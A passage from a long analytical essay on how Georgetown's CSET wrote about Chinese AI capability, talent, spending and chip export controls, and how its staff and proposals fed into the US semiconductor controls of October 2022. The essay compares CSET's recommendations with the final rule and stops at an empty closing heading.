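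On lost sales the authors were more confident. Demand for chips doesn't depend on where factories are, they argued, so if China built fewer factories, other countries would build more and buy the same machines. ASML's chief executive had said much the same about the EUV license. Khan still expected a temporary loss while the industry adjusted, and proposed research funding to make up for it. He started with the $12.5 billion that American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers were expected to earn from factories in China in 2021, took a gross profit margin of 45 percent and assumed two years of depressed sales. About 73 percent of the spending was for chips at 45 nm or below, so withholding all of that equipment would cost them:

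$12.5 billion × 0.45 × 2 × 0.727 ≈ $8.2 billion

He repeated the calculation for narrower controls and compared the results with the harm to Chinese chipmaking.

| Equipment withheld for chips at or below | Cost of using the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm | Suppliers' lost gross profit | Khan's view of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $8.2 billion | Moderate in the near term, as China already had many such factories |
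| 28 nm | 13 times | $6.3 billion | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $920 million | High in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | Minimal | High in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter |

The 16 nm option would cost suppliers about a ninth as much as the 45 nm one and still make Chinese chips five times as expensive to use. All the dollar figures assume that new factories outside China would take two years to open. If they took four, the losses would double. Some Chinese purchases were also made only because of subsidies, and buyers elsewhere would not replace those.

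### Weapons and surveillance before AI safety

The reports gave several reasons for wanting China to depend on foreign chips, and AI safety was among the least prominent. Khan's 2019 brief was mainly about preserving the technological advantages of the United States and its allies. Flynn cited national security, human rights and American leadership in AI. Khan and Flynn made a more military case in their joint paper. They wrote that advanced chips power the computers used to design hypersonic and nuclear weapons, and that they run drones and surveillance systems. They also argued that controlling the supply would give democracies leverage over Beijing's conduct on human rights and regional stability. They didn't mention AI accidents, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or countries cutting precautions in a race.

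In 2021 Khan gave supply security equal emphasis. The United States had only 10 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, and American companies such as Nvidia designed advanced chips but relied on factories abroad. In a crisis, these companies might have no way to make their chips.

He also came closer to the worries of CSET's funder. In a box on AI governance, he proposed that governments track purchases of AI chips and restrict buyers who developed or used AI unsafely or unethically in ways that might set off "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems." This is a recognizable AI safety proposal, but his one concrete example was a foreign government using AI to find security holes for cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. That is a worry about a capable enemy rather than about an AI system that its developers can't control. Elsewhere he listed "advanced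 AI systems" among the most dangerous uses of chips without explaining the danger.

In *Agile Alliances*, Imbrie and colleagues had more to say about racing than any of the chip specialists. They warned that "countries could rush to deploy untested or unsafe AI systems" for fear of losing ground, and that AI in early-warning and command systems could make wars harder to prevent. They proposed that American, European and Chinese experts agree on safety concepts and run small joint projects. They also advised allies to exploit China's dependence on foreign hardware. Countries can do both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated over nuclear weapons while restricting trade. But in arguing for hardware controls, *Agile Alliances* doesn't consider whether they would make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety.

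CSET's leaders knew of these concerns. Matheny and Toner both commented on Flynn's paper and on the alliance report. The authors may have thought, probably correctly, that officials would respond more readily to weapons and surveillance than to accidents with systems nobody had yet built. But a reader could agree with every recommendation in the main chip papers without finding any new reason to worry about racing.

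### Slowing China without hurrying the United States

Keeping chipmaking equipment out of China doesn't give American AI laboratories any more compute, which gave safety-minded supporters a better reason to like equipment controls than most of the reports offered. Khan and Flynn expected the world to buy roughly the same number of chips, with more of them coming from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Anyone persuaded by the case for a lead that Karnofsky described would prefer equipment controls to subsidizing American AI.

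Alongside the controls, Khan recommended public money for chip research, subsidies for American factories and easier immigration for engineers. Some of the research money was meant to make up for lost sales, but he also wanted enough to extend the allied lead in chips. Better chips make AI cheaper to train for anyone who can buy them, and American laboratories would be among the first buyers. He presented these policies as useful with or without export controls, so a cautious government could have adopted the controls alone.

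A larger problem is that the 2020 proposal would have done little at first to slow Chinese AI, because Chinese companies could have kept buying the best foreign chips for commercial work, and commercial companies do much of the work on advanced AI. The United States and its allies would have gained the option of slowing China later. That option might be very valuable to someone who expected AI to become dangerous at an unknown date, since it postpones the confrontation until there is more evidence of the danger. A chip ban slows China sooner but also brings the confrontation forward.

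The reports didn't propose a way to make the leading country spend the extra time on precautions. Khan's system for tracking AI chips would have covered sales to "countries of concern," but not an American company training an equally dangerous AI system. *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, sums up Buchanan's own view as being that leadership in compute gives the United States "time, not safety."

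The authors also paid little attention to how the policy might change China's own pace. Khan warned in 2019 that controls could raise tensions and invite retaliation, and in 2021 he examined the likely forms, all in trade and industry: limits on exports of rare earths and gallium, a bigger push to build chips at home, and penalties on foreign companies. He didn't discuss whether Chinese developers, expecting to lose access to foreign chips, would stockpile them and rush to train their systems before the supply stopped.

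## What CSET wrote about Chinese capability, talent and AI accidents

CSET's chip reports gave officials a plan for holding China back. The center's defenders reply that its other research calmed Washington by showing that Chinese AI was weaker than officials feared. Both views appeared in November 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. A commission that advises Congress had just recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general ability, and forum members were asking in a long-running thread, *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), whether their movement was partly to blame.

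A commenter, Habryka, had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but he gave this only even odds of being true. Another commenter, Dicentra, recalled that people saw CSET under Matheny as "very anti-escalatory" toward China, and that much of its early work showed Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed. According to Dicentra, people from the movement took part in that work because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Dicentra was less sure about the export controls, which some of the same people supported.

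Habryka replied that the controls were a central example of hawkishness, because the main motive he had seen for them was to beat China in AI. Dicentra responded that some supporters liked them because they set China back without pushing the United States forward. Habryka also credited Toner with trying to dispel hawkish views. A third commenter, MichaelDickens, skimmed two CSET testimonies that the commission listed. He thought neither was clearly for or against an arms race, though their tone seemed vaguely in favor to him.

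None of this is strong evidence. It consists of one anonymous person's memories, some rumors that Habryka labeled as rumors, and a skim. But CSET's publications are public, so anyone can check whether the calming research exists and how much alarming research CSET also published. Readers can't tell from the publications what the researchers privately hoped to achieve.

### How much China was spending

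The best example for Dicentra's side is a paper on China's AI spending. In July 2018, US Air Force General VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't explain her method or specify that she meant government research. Commentators still compared her $70 billion figure with the Pentagon's research budget, which made China appear to be outspending the United States many times over.

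In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate what the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development in 2018. China's finance ministry publishes totals for research but doesn't separate out AI, so they estimated AI's share from programs that describe their projects. For basic research, they searched the grants of the country's largest funder for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 awards, worth 3.1 percent of its grant money. The funder's own statistics gave a similar share.

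For applied research and development, they read 40 government calls for proposals, which described 594 projects. Of these, 22 met a strict test that required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. With a looser test that also counted robotics and "smart" systems, the number rose to 85. After adjusting for the size of each program and for projects that were mostly hardware, they estimated AI's share at 3 to 10 percent.

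Military research was the hardest part to estimate, because China doesn't publish a budget for it. CSET took all the science spending that the ministry had not explained and treated it as potentially military. It then assumed that 60 percent of this spending was for research and that 1 to 10 percent of that research was on AI.

| Type of research | Total in 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
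|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million |
| Applied and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | Up to about $90 billion | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in the exact range but moderate to high confidence that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. For the 2018 total to reach $70 billion, AI would have had to account for more than three-quarters of the Chinese government's research spending, even counting all the unexplained money. They concluded that Chinese spending was of the same order of magnitude as the roughly $5 billion that the US government planned for 2020.

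Acharya and Arnold also looked at guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds whose announced targets often appear in alarming comparisons. On generous assumptions, the funds put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, but most of that money did not fund research, and the funds routinely failed to raise what they announced. A fair comparison would also have to count private American investment, which Acharya and Arnold expected to favor the United States.

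As Dicentra described, CSET took a frightening number circulating in Washington and showed that people were misusing it. MIT Technology Review reported that the new figures "directly oppose the prevailing narrative." The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) accepted the estimate but dismissed its importance, arguing that "all AI is military AI." Acharya and Arnold presented their finding as a factual correction. They didn't connect it to arms races, and they left officials to decide whether a smaller Chinese budget was a reason to relax.

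### Chinese researchers as an American advantage

Also in December 2019, CSET published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, a study of where foreign AI researchers go after American universities train them. Many people in Washington believed that these researchers were increasingly taking their skills home. CSET tested this belief using career data on 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates, along with 43,000 immigration records and several surveys.

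About 90 percent of the international graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80 percent were still there five years later. That five-year rate was above 90 percent for graduates from China and about 75 percent for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of all the graduates left, and fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China, so at most about 4 percent of the whole group ended up there. The researchers found no sign that retention had fallen in recent years.

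They feared that American immigration policy would waste this advantage. An Indian AI graduate applying for permanent residency might have to wait around 50 years, according to one estimate they cited. They proposed exempting graduates in needed fields from numerical caps, creating a visa for entrepreneurs and writing into law the program that lets foreign students work after graduating. They also wanted the government to address "legitimate" security concerns without broadly restricting foreign researchers.

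CSET was therefore arguing for openness to Chinese-born scientists in 2019, when suspicion of them was rising, but its stated reason was rivalry. The summary opens with "U.S. competitiveness" and describes foreign graduates as a vital asset in an international competition for AI leadership. Remco Zwetsloot, who led much of CSET's work on talent, made this reasoning more explicit in *China's Approach to Tech Talent*. He wrote that Chinese officials see America's ability to keep Chinese talent as a serious obstacle to their ambitions, and that broad restrictions would put that advantage at risk.

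This was probably good tactics. An official who wants to beat China might relax visa rules to deprive Beijing of engineers, but won't do so out of generosity. But the argument only applies to people who stay. It gives no reason to welcome a Chinese student who plans to go home, or to let American and Chinese laboratories work together on AI safety. An official who decides that a group of students is more of a spying risk than an asset can use the same reasoning to keep them out.

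Recruiting China's best researchers poses a further difficulty for a funder worried about haste because, unlike controls on chipmaking equipment, it speeds up the United States as well as slowing China. The policy has helped the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) still described America's strength in AI as built on Chinese talent. Someone who thinks advanced AI is safest in American hands has more reason to welcome this than someone who wants everybody to go slower.

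### A projection that traveled

Zwetsloot also led the study behind CSET's best-known alarming statistic about talent. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), compared with about 40,000 in the United States.

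The method was simple. For every 100 people who had started a Chinese STEM doctorate, about 93 graduated six years later, so they multiplied the 83,134 people who started in 2019 by that ratio. The US government doesn't publish equivalent figures for new students. For the United States they took the number of graduates in 2019 and assumed growth of 2.85 percent a year, the rate at which new enrollments had been growing:

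China: 83,134 × 0.93 ≈ 77,000

United States: 33,759 × 1.0285⁶ ≈ 40,000

The early results support the projection, which was 55,396 Chinese doctorates and 36,728 American ones for 2022. ITIF's *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) puts the actual numbers at 50,970 and 33,820. Both projections were almost 9 percent too high, perhaps partly because the sources define STEM differently, but the ratio between the countries was almost exactly right. The years after 2022 are a harder test because the large classes that entered Chinese programs from 2017 onward began to finish then.

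Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison depended heavily on which fields were counted. With social sciences included, the United States was still ahead in 2019, by 43,398 doctorates to 41,890, although China would pass it by 2025 on that measure too. They found that about 45 percent of Chinese doctorates came from the country's most elite universities, but couldn't tell how many graduates had advanced skills. Because China has about four times as many people, even 77,000 STEM doctorates a year would be only about half as many per person as in the United States.

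But the more frightening framing also came from CSET. It highlighted that China would lead by more than three to one in STEM PhD graduates if foreign students at American universities weren't counted, a strange comparison from a team that had shown how many of those students stay. It also warned that the gap "could undermine U.S. long-term economic and national security," a line Axios quoted in *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021).

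Business Roundtable's *The State of Immigration* repeats the same two figures under a heading about the "Race for Global Talent," but omits the word "doctoral" and presents them as the number of STEM graduates each country will produce. That makes the figure for China far too low, since ITIF reports that China was awarding nearly two million first degrees in science and engineering a year by 2020. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large American companies, was arguing for more immigration, which CSET also favored, but a reader would still learn mainly that the United States was losing.

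### Technology transfer and the Chinese military

William Hannas, a former CIA analyst on CSET's founding team, co-wrote one of the center's first papers, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, September 2019). It described programs that had operated for decades and gave China early access to foreign inventions. Hannas and Chang judged that the main methods were not illegal, which they found encouraging in one way, but added that many transfers went unmonitored. They had little confidence that persuasion or penalties would get Beijing to stop.

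Their recommendations were milder than that diagnosis. By CSET's summary, they included collecting more data, setting standards for judging transfers and explaining the government's concerns to technology companies, but also bringing in more AI experts from abroad and expanding America's own science base. *Untangling the Web* (Imbrie and Fedasiuk, 2020) likewise called for a "targeted, collaborative, and agile" response by the United States and its allies. CSET's papers rarely proposed treating all Chinese researchers as suspects, even when describing a threat. The papers nonetheless found that China was getting more foreign technology than Western governments knew about.

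CSET also studied what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, was buying. In 2021 its researchers reviewed more than 18,300 public contracts and concluded, the South China Morning Post reported, that the PLA could be spending at least as much on AI as the US military. Two years earlier, MIT Technology Review had concluded from CSET's budget estimate that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. The two studies used different evidence, and both sets of researchers stressed how much China keeps secret. An official who read only one study would have formed a very different impression depending on which one it was.

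In 2022, CSET reported that the PLA relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. Readers can find this reassuring, because it shows that the Chinese military is dependent and vulnerable, or alarming, because it shows that American companies are helping to equip it.

The largest study of this kind came out in September 2025 and covered nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards. Toner told ChinaTalk that the biggest contracts went to state-owned companies but that most awards went to private firms and universities outside the traditional defense industry. Two CSET researchers, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, wrote in Foreign Policy that the merging of China's civilian and military technology was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing—it is a reality." According to CSET, the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports, and John Moolenaar, who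 chairs the House committee on China, spoke at the conference about it.

Contract records are better evidence than speeches about military AI because they show what the PLA has agreed to buy, though not whether the systems work. The study also weakens CSET's earlier case for selling chips to Chinese companies but not to the military. If hundreds of ordinary companies and universities supply the military, exporters will find it much harder to tell those two kinds of customer apart.

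Hannas's team has turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its account of 2025, CSET says the team published several reports showing that China is "aggressively pursuing" AGI by many routes while American companies concentrate on generative AI, and that this variety could threaten American leadership. Hannas and Chang made the same argument in The Diplomat. For anyone who fears a race to AGI, this is the most worrying of CSET's themes, because an official who believes China is trying hard to reach AGI first, in ways American companies have neglected, has an obvious reason to speed up.

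### The case that China was behind

Toner made her most direct attempt to calm Washington in 2023, when she published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in Foreign Affairs with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. The article disputed the argument, common since ChatGPT's release, that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China would overtake it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just warned Congress that regulation might slow American industry enough for China "or somebody else" to move faster.

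Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China was years behind in large language models, the systems that power chatbots. Chinese researchers they spoke to put the gap at at least two or three years. Some famous Chinese achievements were also less impressive than they seemed. The press had celebrated a model called WuDao 2.0 for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but its builders had reached that total by combining several models. Parameters are the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information. When the search company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its response to ChatGPT, it showed only recorded examples.

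The three authors also found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips but only three trained on Chinese ones. Censorship was another burden, since nobody knows how to make a language model always avoid forbidden subjects without making it less useful. Beijing had also already imposed stricter rules on AI companies than Washington had. They wrote that Americans had overestimated a rival before, when officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

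Of everything CSET's staff wrote about China, this comes closest to what Open Philanthropy said it wanted in 2019. It was written to keep fear of China from becoming an excuse for fewer precautions, so it addresses race dynamics as well as talk of a race. It also supports Habryka's remark about Toner.

But Toner, Xiao and Ding rested the case for caution largely on the size of the American lead, which has since shrunk. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reported in 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months, was down to two or three. Someone who accepted in 2023 that the United States could regulate because China was far behind might now conclude that it can't. They also doubted that well-designed regulation would slow American companies much at all, an argument that doesn't depend on the lead, but they gave it far less space. An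 official could read the facts about Nvidia chips as a reason to regulate calmly or as proof that the chip controls were hitting the right target.

### Accidents and agreements

CSET wrote about safety from its first year. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, looked for practical ways for the United States, China and Russia to cooperate to keep military AI from failing dangerously. They drew lessons from earlier dealings between rivals. Richard Danzig had asked for much the same thing a year earlier, in the report that influenced Open Philanthropy's grant.

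Two years later CSET published a series of short guides, beginning with Tim Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021). The guides explained to officials why an AI system can break down in unfamiliar conditions, why people struggle to see what it is doing, and why it may pursue goals its designers didn't intend. Zachary Arnold, who had co-written the spending estimate, then wrote *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021) with Toner. They used realistic invented scenarios to show how failures could spread as more industries adopted AI. They wanted governments to share information about accidents and near misses, fund safety research, develop standards and tests, and work with other countries to reduce the risk.

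*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, examined how governments could use costly signals to avoid escalating by mistake. These are promises or actions that are more believable than ordinary statements because the sender loses something if it goes back on its word. The paper also applied the idea to companies, giving the example of Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, instead of adding to the rush after ChatGPT. In that example, the paper treated competition between two American companies as a danger in its own right, with no Chinese rival involved.

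More recently the center has studied AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up AI progress well beyond what governments can follow. It held a closed workshop on the subject in July 2025 and published the results as *When AI Builds AI* in 2026. Toner told ChinaTalk that she wanted to expand this kind of work and was hiring for it. She was less hopeful about an agreement with Beijing. She said people in AI safety often ask why the two governments aren't discussing how to avoid a race to superintelligence, and her answer was that nobody agrees on what the problem is. She had recently attended a discussion where even the Chinese organizers disagreed with one another about it.

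CSET therefore did a fair amount of the work its funder hoped for. These papers cover the accidents that the chip specialists left out, and senior CSET staff wrote several of them. But CSET doesn't seem to have become known for them. In its 2025 annual report, CSET credits its contract study with informing oversight of chip exports, and describes the workshop on automated research as groundwork for advice it might give later.

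### Sorting the work

To compare these publications, this section labels each one by its main finding or aim. A work "raises" the perceived threat if its main finding would give an American official a reason to think China is stronger or more dangerous than previously thought, and "lowers" it if the finding would give a reason to think the opposite. A work "proposes cooperation" if its chief aim is to help rivals reduce a shared danger, which excludes working with allies against China. All other works are labeled "none." Tone does not affect the label, so the talent study belongs under "lowers" despite its competitive language.

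In March 2026, CSET published *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, by Daniels and Hanna Dohmen. They argued that China hopes to gain influence abroad by spreading open models, which anyone can download and adapt. To keep America's technological lead, they recommended more support for open models at home, more permissive licenses and a "recalibration" of export controls. The paper goes under "raises," though the threat is to American influence and not to anyone's safety.

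| Effect on perceived threat | While Matheny was director | After he left |
|---|---|---|
| Raises | Hannas and Chang; Imbrie and Fedasiuk | Zwetsloot and colleagues; PLA purchases (2021); PLA contracts (2025); China's pursuit of AGI (2025); open models (2026) |
| Lowers | Acharya and Arnold; *Keeping Top AI Talent* | *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* |
| Proposes cooperation | Imbrie and Kania | *Decoding Intentions* |
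| None | | *Key Concepts in AI Safety*; *AI Accidents*; *When AI Builds AI* |

The table leaves out the chip reports and the 2022 study of the PLA's chips, which fits under both "raises" and "lowers." On this evidence, Dicentra was right that CSET did calming research under Matheny, and it was good research. But the center was also publishing warnings about Chinese technology transfer at the time, so "very anti-escalatory" describes some of its authors better than it describes the institution. Habryka's criticism was about export controls, and nothing in the table rebuts it. Among the works published after Matheny left, alarming ones outnumber calming ones five to one.

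That ratio describes 15 entries chosen from hundreds of publications, so it is not an estimate of CSET's whole output. Newspapers and annual reports tend to pick out striking findings about China. A proper test would draw publications at random and have two people label them separately, without knowing which side of the argument the result would help.

The labels are also an unreliable guide to what readers will take away, because even a calming report can carry a race message. Foreign Policy magazine cited CSET's finding that 91 percent of Chinese AI doctoral graduates were still in the United States after five years. That should reassure anyone who worries that American universities are training China's AI workforce. But when CSET announced the citation on its website, it presented the figure as evidence of one of America's greatest advantages "in the AI competition with China."

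## How CSET's ideas and staff reached the October 2022 chip controls

By 2021, several people who had written or overseen CSET's chip papers were working on chip policy in the White House. It is therefore easy to show that CSET's work reached officials, since one of them, Saif Khan, had written some of it. It is much harder to tell whether the October 2022 controls would have come about without CSET.

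The two detailed accounts are The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous, and a Carnegie Endowment history of President Biden's China strategy (2026). The Carnegie history adds interviews, but it is not an independent check on CSET's role, because it cites The Wire China's article and two former White House officials for its statement that many of Biden's technology advisers had developed their thinking at places such as CSET.

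### Four careers

Jason Matheny oversaw technology policy at the White House, in a post shared between the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. He left four months before the controls came out and now runs the RAND Corporation, a large research organization.

Tarun Chhabra, who had co-written *Agile Alliances*, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls and that he got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate on them. He is now head of national security policy at Anthropic.

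Khan, CSET's main author on chips, also joined the administration and helped design the controls. Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who had been running CSET's CyberAI program, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained. The act lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his White House work.

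Chris McGuire, another of the designers, took a different route to Chhabra's team at the NSC. He joined it from the National Security Commission on AI, where he had been director of research on loan from the State Department. In his congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) described developing export control policy at both the White House and the State Department.

### The commission's version of the plan

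Matheny served on the National Security Commission on AI, a congressional body led by former Google chairman Eric Schmidt. The commission published its final report, about 750 pages long, in March 2021.

The commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for chipmaking equipment, under which officials would refuse export licenses unless there was a good reason to grant them. According to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the policy would cover equipment able to make chips at 16 nm and below, particularly extreme ultraviolet and immersion lithography machines. At the time, only the extreme ultraviolet machines were off limits to Chinese companies.

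This is very close to what CSET had proposed. Khan had singled out the same two kinds of machine in 2019, and in January 2021 he had calculated the effects of a 16 nm cutoff. But the similarity doesn't establish who influenced whom. Matheny belonged to both CSET and the commission while McGuire's researchers were studying the same problem, and the commission could have chosen 16 nm independently, because that is where factories change how they build transistors.

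The commission's stated motives also resembled those in CSET's chip papers. In *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express, a commission official said that China was aggressively promoting authoritarianism around the world and that "it boils down to semiconductors."

### From a plan to a rule

During the presidential transition, Biden's incoming technology staff were told to work on equipment controls. The Carnegie Endowment reports that by the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology team had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the cabinet-level national security committee had approved it. A plan for the first controls was ready late that year. Biden signed off by early 2022, but the rule did not appear until October.

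A dispute inside the administration caused part of the delay. The NSC and the departments of Defense, State and Energy wanted tight controls, while the Treasury and, less vocally, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more doubtful. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They thought that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI kept running on American technology, and that a cutoff would push Beijing to build its own chip industry.

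On AI chips, the Treasury's position was close to that of Khan and Carrick Flynn, who had argued in 2020 for continuing to sell to commercial buyers. Former CSET staff were now helping to design the opposite policy. But CSET and the commission had also argued that China would find it very hard to build its own chipmaking equipment, and supporters of the controls could still use this against the Treasury's prediction.

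Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, later also rejected the dependence argument. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he cited Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, as evidence that China learns a foreign technology and then takes over the market for it. On this view, the United States would lose little by giving up the sales, because it could not keep China as a dependent customer for long.

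The decision became more urgent in 2022 because Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. Former officials say this made it easier to go ahead with the controls. On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

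Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the wider change of policy on September 16. Washington had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, but now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials feared that China could link enough older chips together to match the computing power of newer ones. Khan had argued in 2019 that training AI on old chips would be far too expensive, but by 2022 officials assumed that China would find a way around the cost.

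### What the October 2022 controls covered

The Commerce Department announced the controls on October 7. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which Estevez ran, began enforcing the equipment restrictions that day, the rules on American workers on October 12, and the restrictions on chips on October 21.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained the design of the controls within days in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. A chip needed a license if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to share their results constantly, so the data speed separates data center chips from equally powerful ones in video game consoles. Officials would presume that they should deny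 any application to sell such a chip in China, even to an American company with a data center there.

The controls also applied to chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods if companies used certain American technology or software to make them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by designing its own AI chip and having TSMC make it in Taiwan.

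The bureau restricted equipment for making processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, short-term memory chips at 18 nm and below, and storage chips with 128 or more layers. Chinese factories already working at those levels also lost access to many older tools. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only reached mass production at 14 nm that year, eight years after Intel, and Allen thought the U.S. government was trying to put that production line out of business. The bureau also restricted the parts China would need to build its own chipmaking machines, and it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a license.

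| Subject | CSET's papers, 2019 to January 2021 | October 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Keep selling to commercial buyers; block the military and surveillance state | Presume denial for every buyer in China |
| Chipmaking equipment | Withhold lithography machines and other advanced tools; Khan costed cutoffs from 45 to 5 nm | Presume denial for Chinese factories at 16 or 14 nm and below, with separate limits for memory |
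| Supercomputers | Block sales of AI chips to supercomputing centers | Restrict a wider range of goods for any supercomputer in China, with extra limits on 28 listed organizations |
| Allies | Don't control an item unless every country that makes it joins | Act before reaching agreement with Japan and the Netherlands |

The last row makes the difference look larger than it was. At a public CNAS event on October 27, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez said that only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list. Khan's condition was therefore met for those tools, at least until a Dutch or Japanese company developed a competing tool. But this also means the list left out the immersion lithography machines at the center of CSET's plan, and Washington still needed the Dutch and Japanese governments' cooperation to control those.

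The complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China was the biggest departure from CSET's proposals, and it surprised people who followed the industry. The bureau explained that China deliberately removes the barriers between its civilian and military industries, which makes it hard to know who will use an export. Allen pointed to the government's 2015 attempt to stop Intel from supplying Chinese military supercomputer centers, which got the banned processors anyway through shell companies.

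Flynn had drawn a different lesson from the same ban, citing the TaihuLight supercomputer as a warning that restricting chips helps China's industry. Allen's example suggests that restricting only military buyers achieves little. Both can be true, and together they explain why the administration restricted chip sales to all buyers and also restricted chipmaking equipment. Banning only the chips would have given Chinese chipmakers more customers, while restricting only the equipment would have left China's military able to keep buying American chips through intermediaries.

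### Weapons, language models and the wish for a lead

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human rights reasons for the controls in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also accused China of using AI to monitor its citizens without regard for their rights. Estevez told the CNAS audience that the controls were "purely about national security" and spoke of sensors, precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft.

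Chhabra gave a different emphasis three years later, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said language model development had been "a big focus" in 2022, but people could most easily understand that the chips went into computers used for nuclear modeling and weapons design. He said this was true, but not at a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that 0.5 to 2 percent of the chips went to such uses.

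So the official reasons were accurate but, by Chhabra's account, were chosen partly because people could understand them. His memory may be unreliable, because he was speaking after ChatGPT had made language models famous, and he works for a company that sells one and supports export controls. But some evidence from 2022 supports his account. The limit on data speed is consistent with an aim of restricting chips for training large AI models, although supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions also need fast connections. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, Allen was already describing the chip ban as an attempt to strangle China's AI industry.

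The Carnegie Endowment goes further and reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence. The footnote for that sentence is weak. It names a White House summary of a meeting with Xi Jinping and links to a McKinsey article explaining the term. A former White House official is the source for a narrower claim, that the NSC team expected AI's abilities to grow very quickly with computing power. If so, a small early restriction would have a large effect later, which was a reason to hurry.

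Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, doesn't believe the military explanation for the controls. He told The Wire China that it was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. Ball did not help make the 2022 rule, and he may underrate how sincerely its designers worried about China's armed forces, which the Pentagon feared were catching up. But he is right that a ban on sales to every Chinese company mostly affects ordinary businesses.

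None of these reasons is about AI escaping human control or developers cutting precautions in a race. According to the Carnegie Endowment, AI safety became part of the administration's efforts to limit its rivalry with China only late in Biden's term. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had always worked to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy," as well as to keep the United States ahead of China. The designers of the controls may also have had safety concerns that they thought would not persuade anyone in 2022. But the less public motive Chhabra described was to keep a lead. He told ChinaTalk that without the controls "we'd be in a much tighter race today," and that this would be bad for national security.

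### Would it have happened without CSET?

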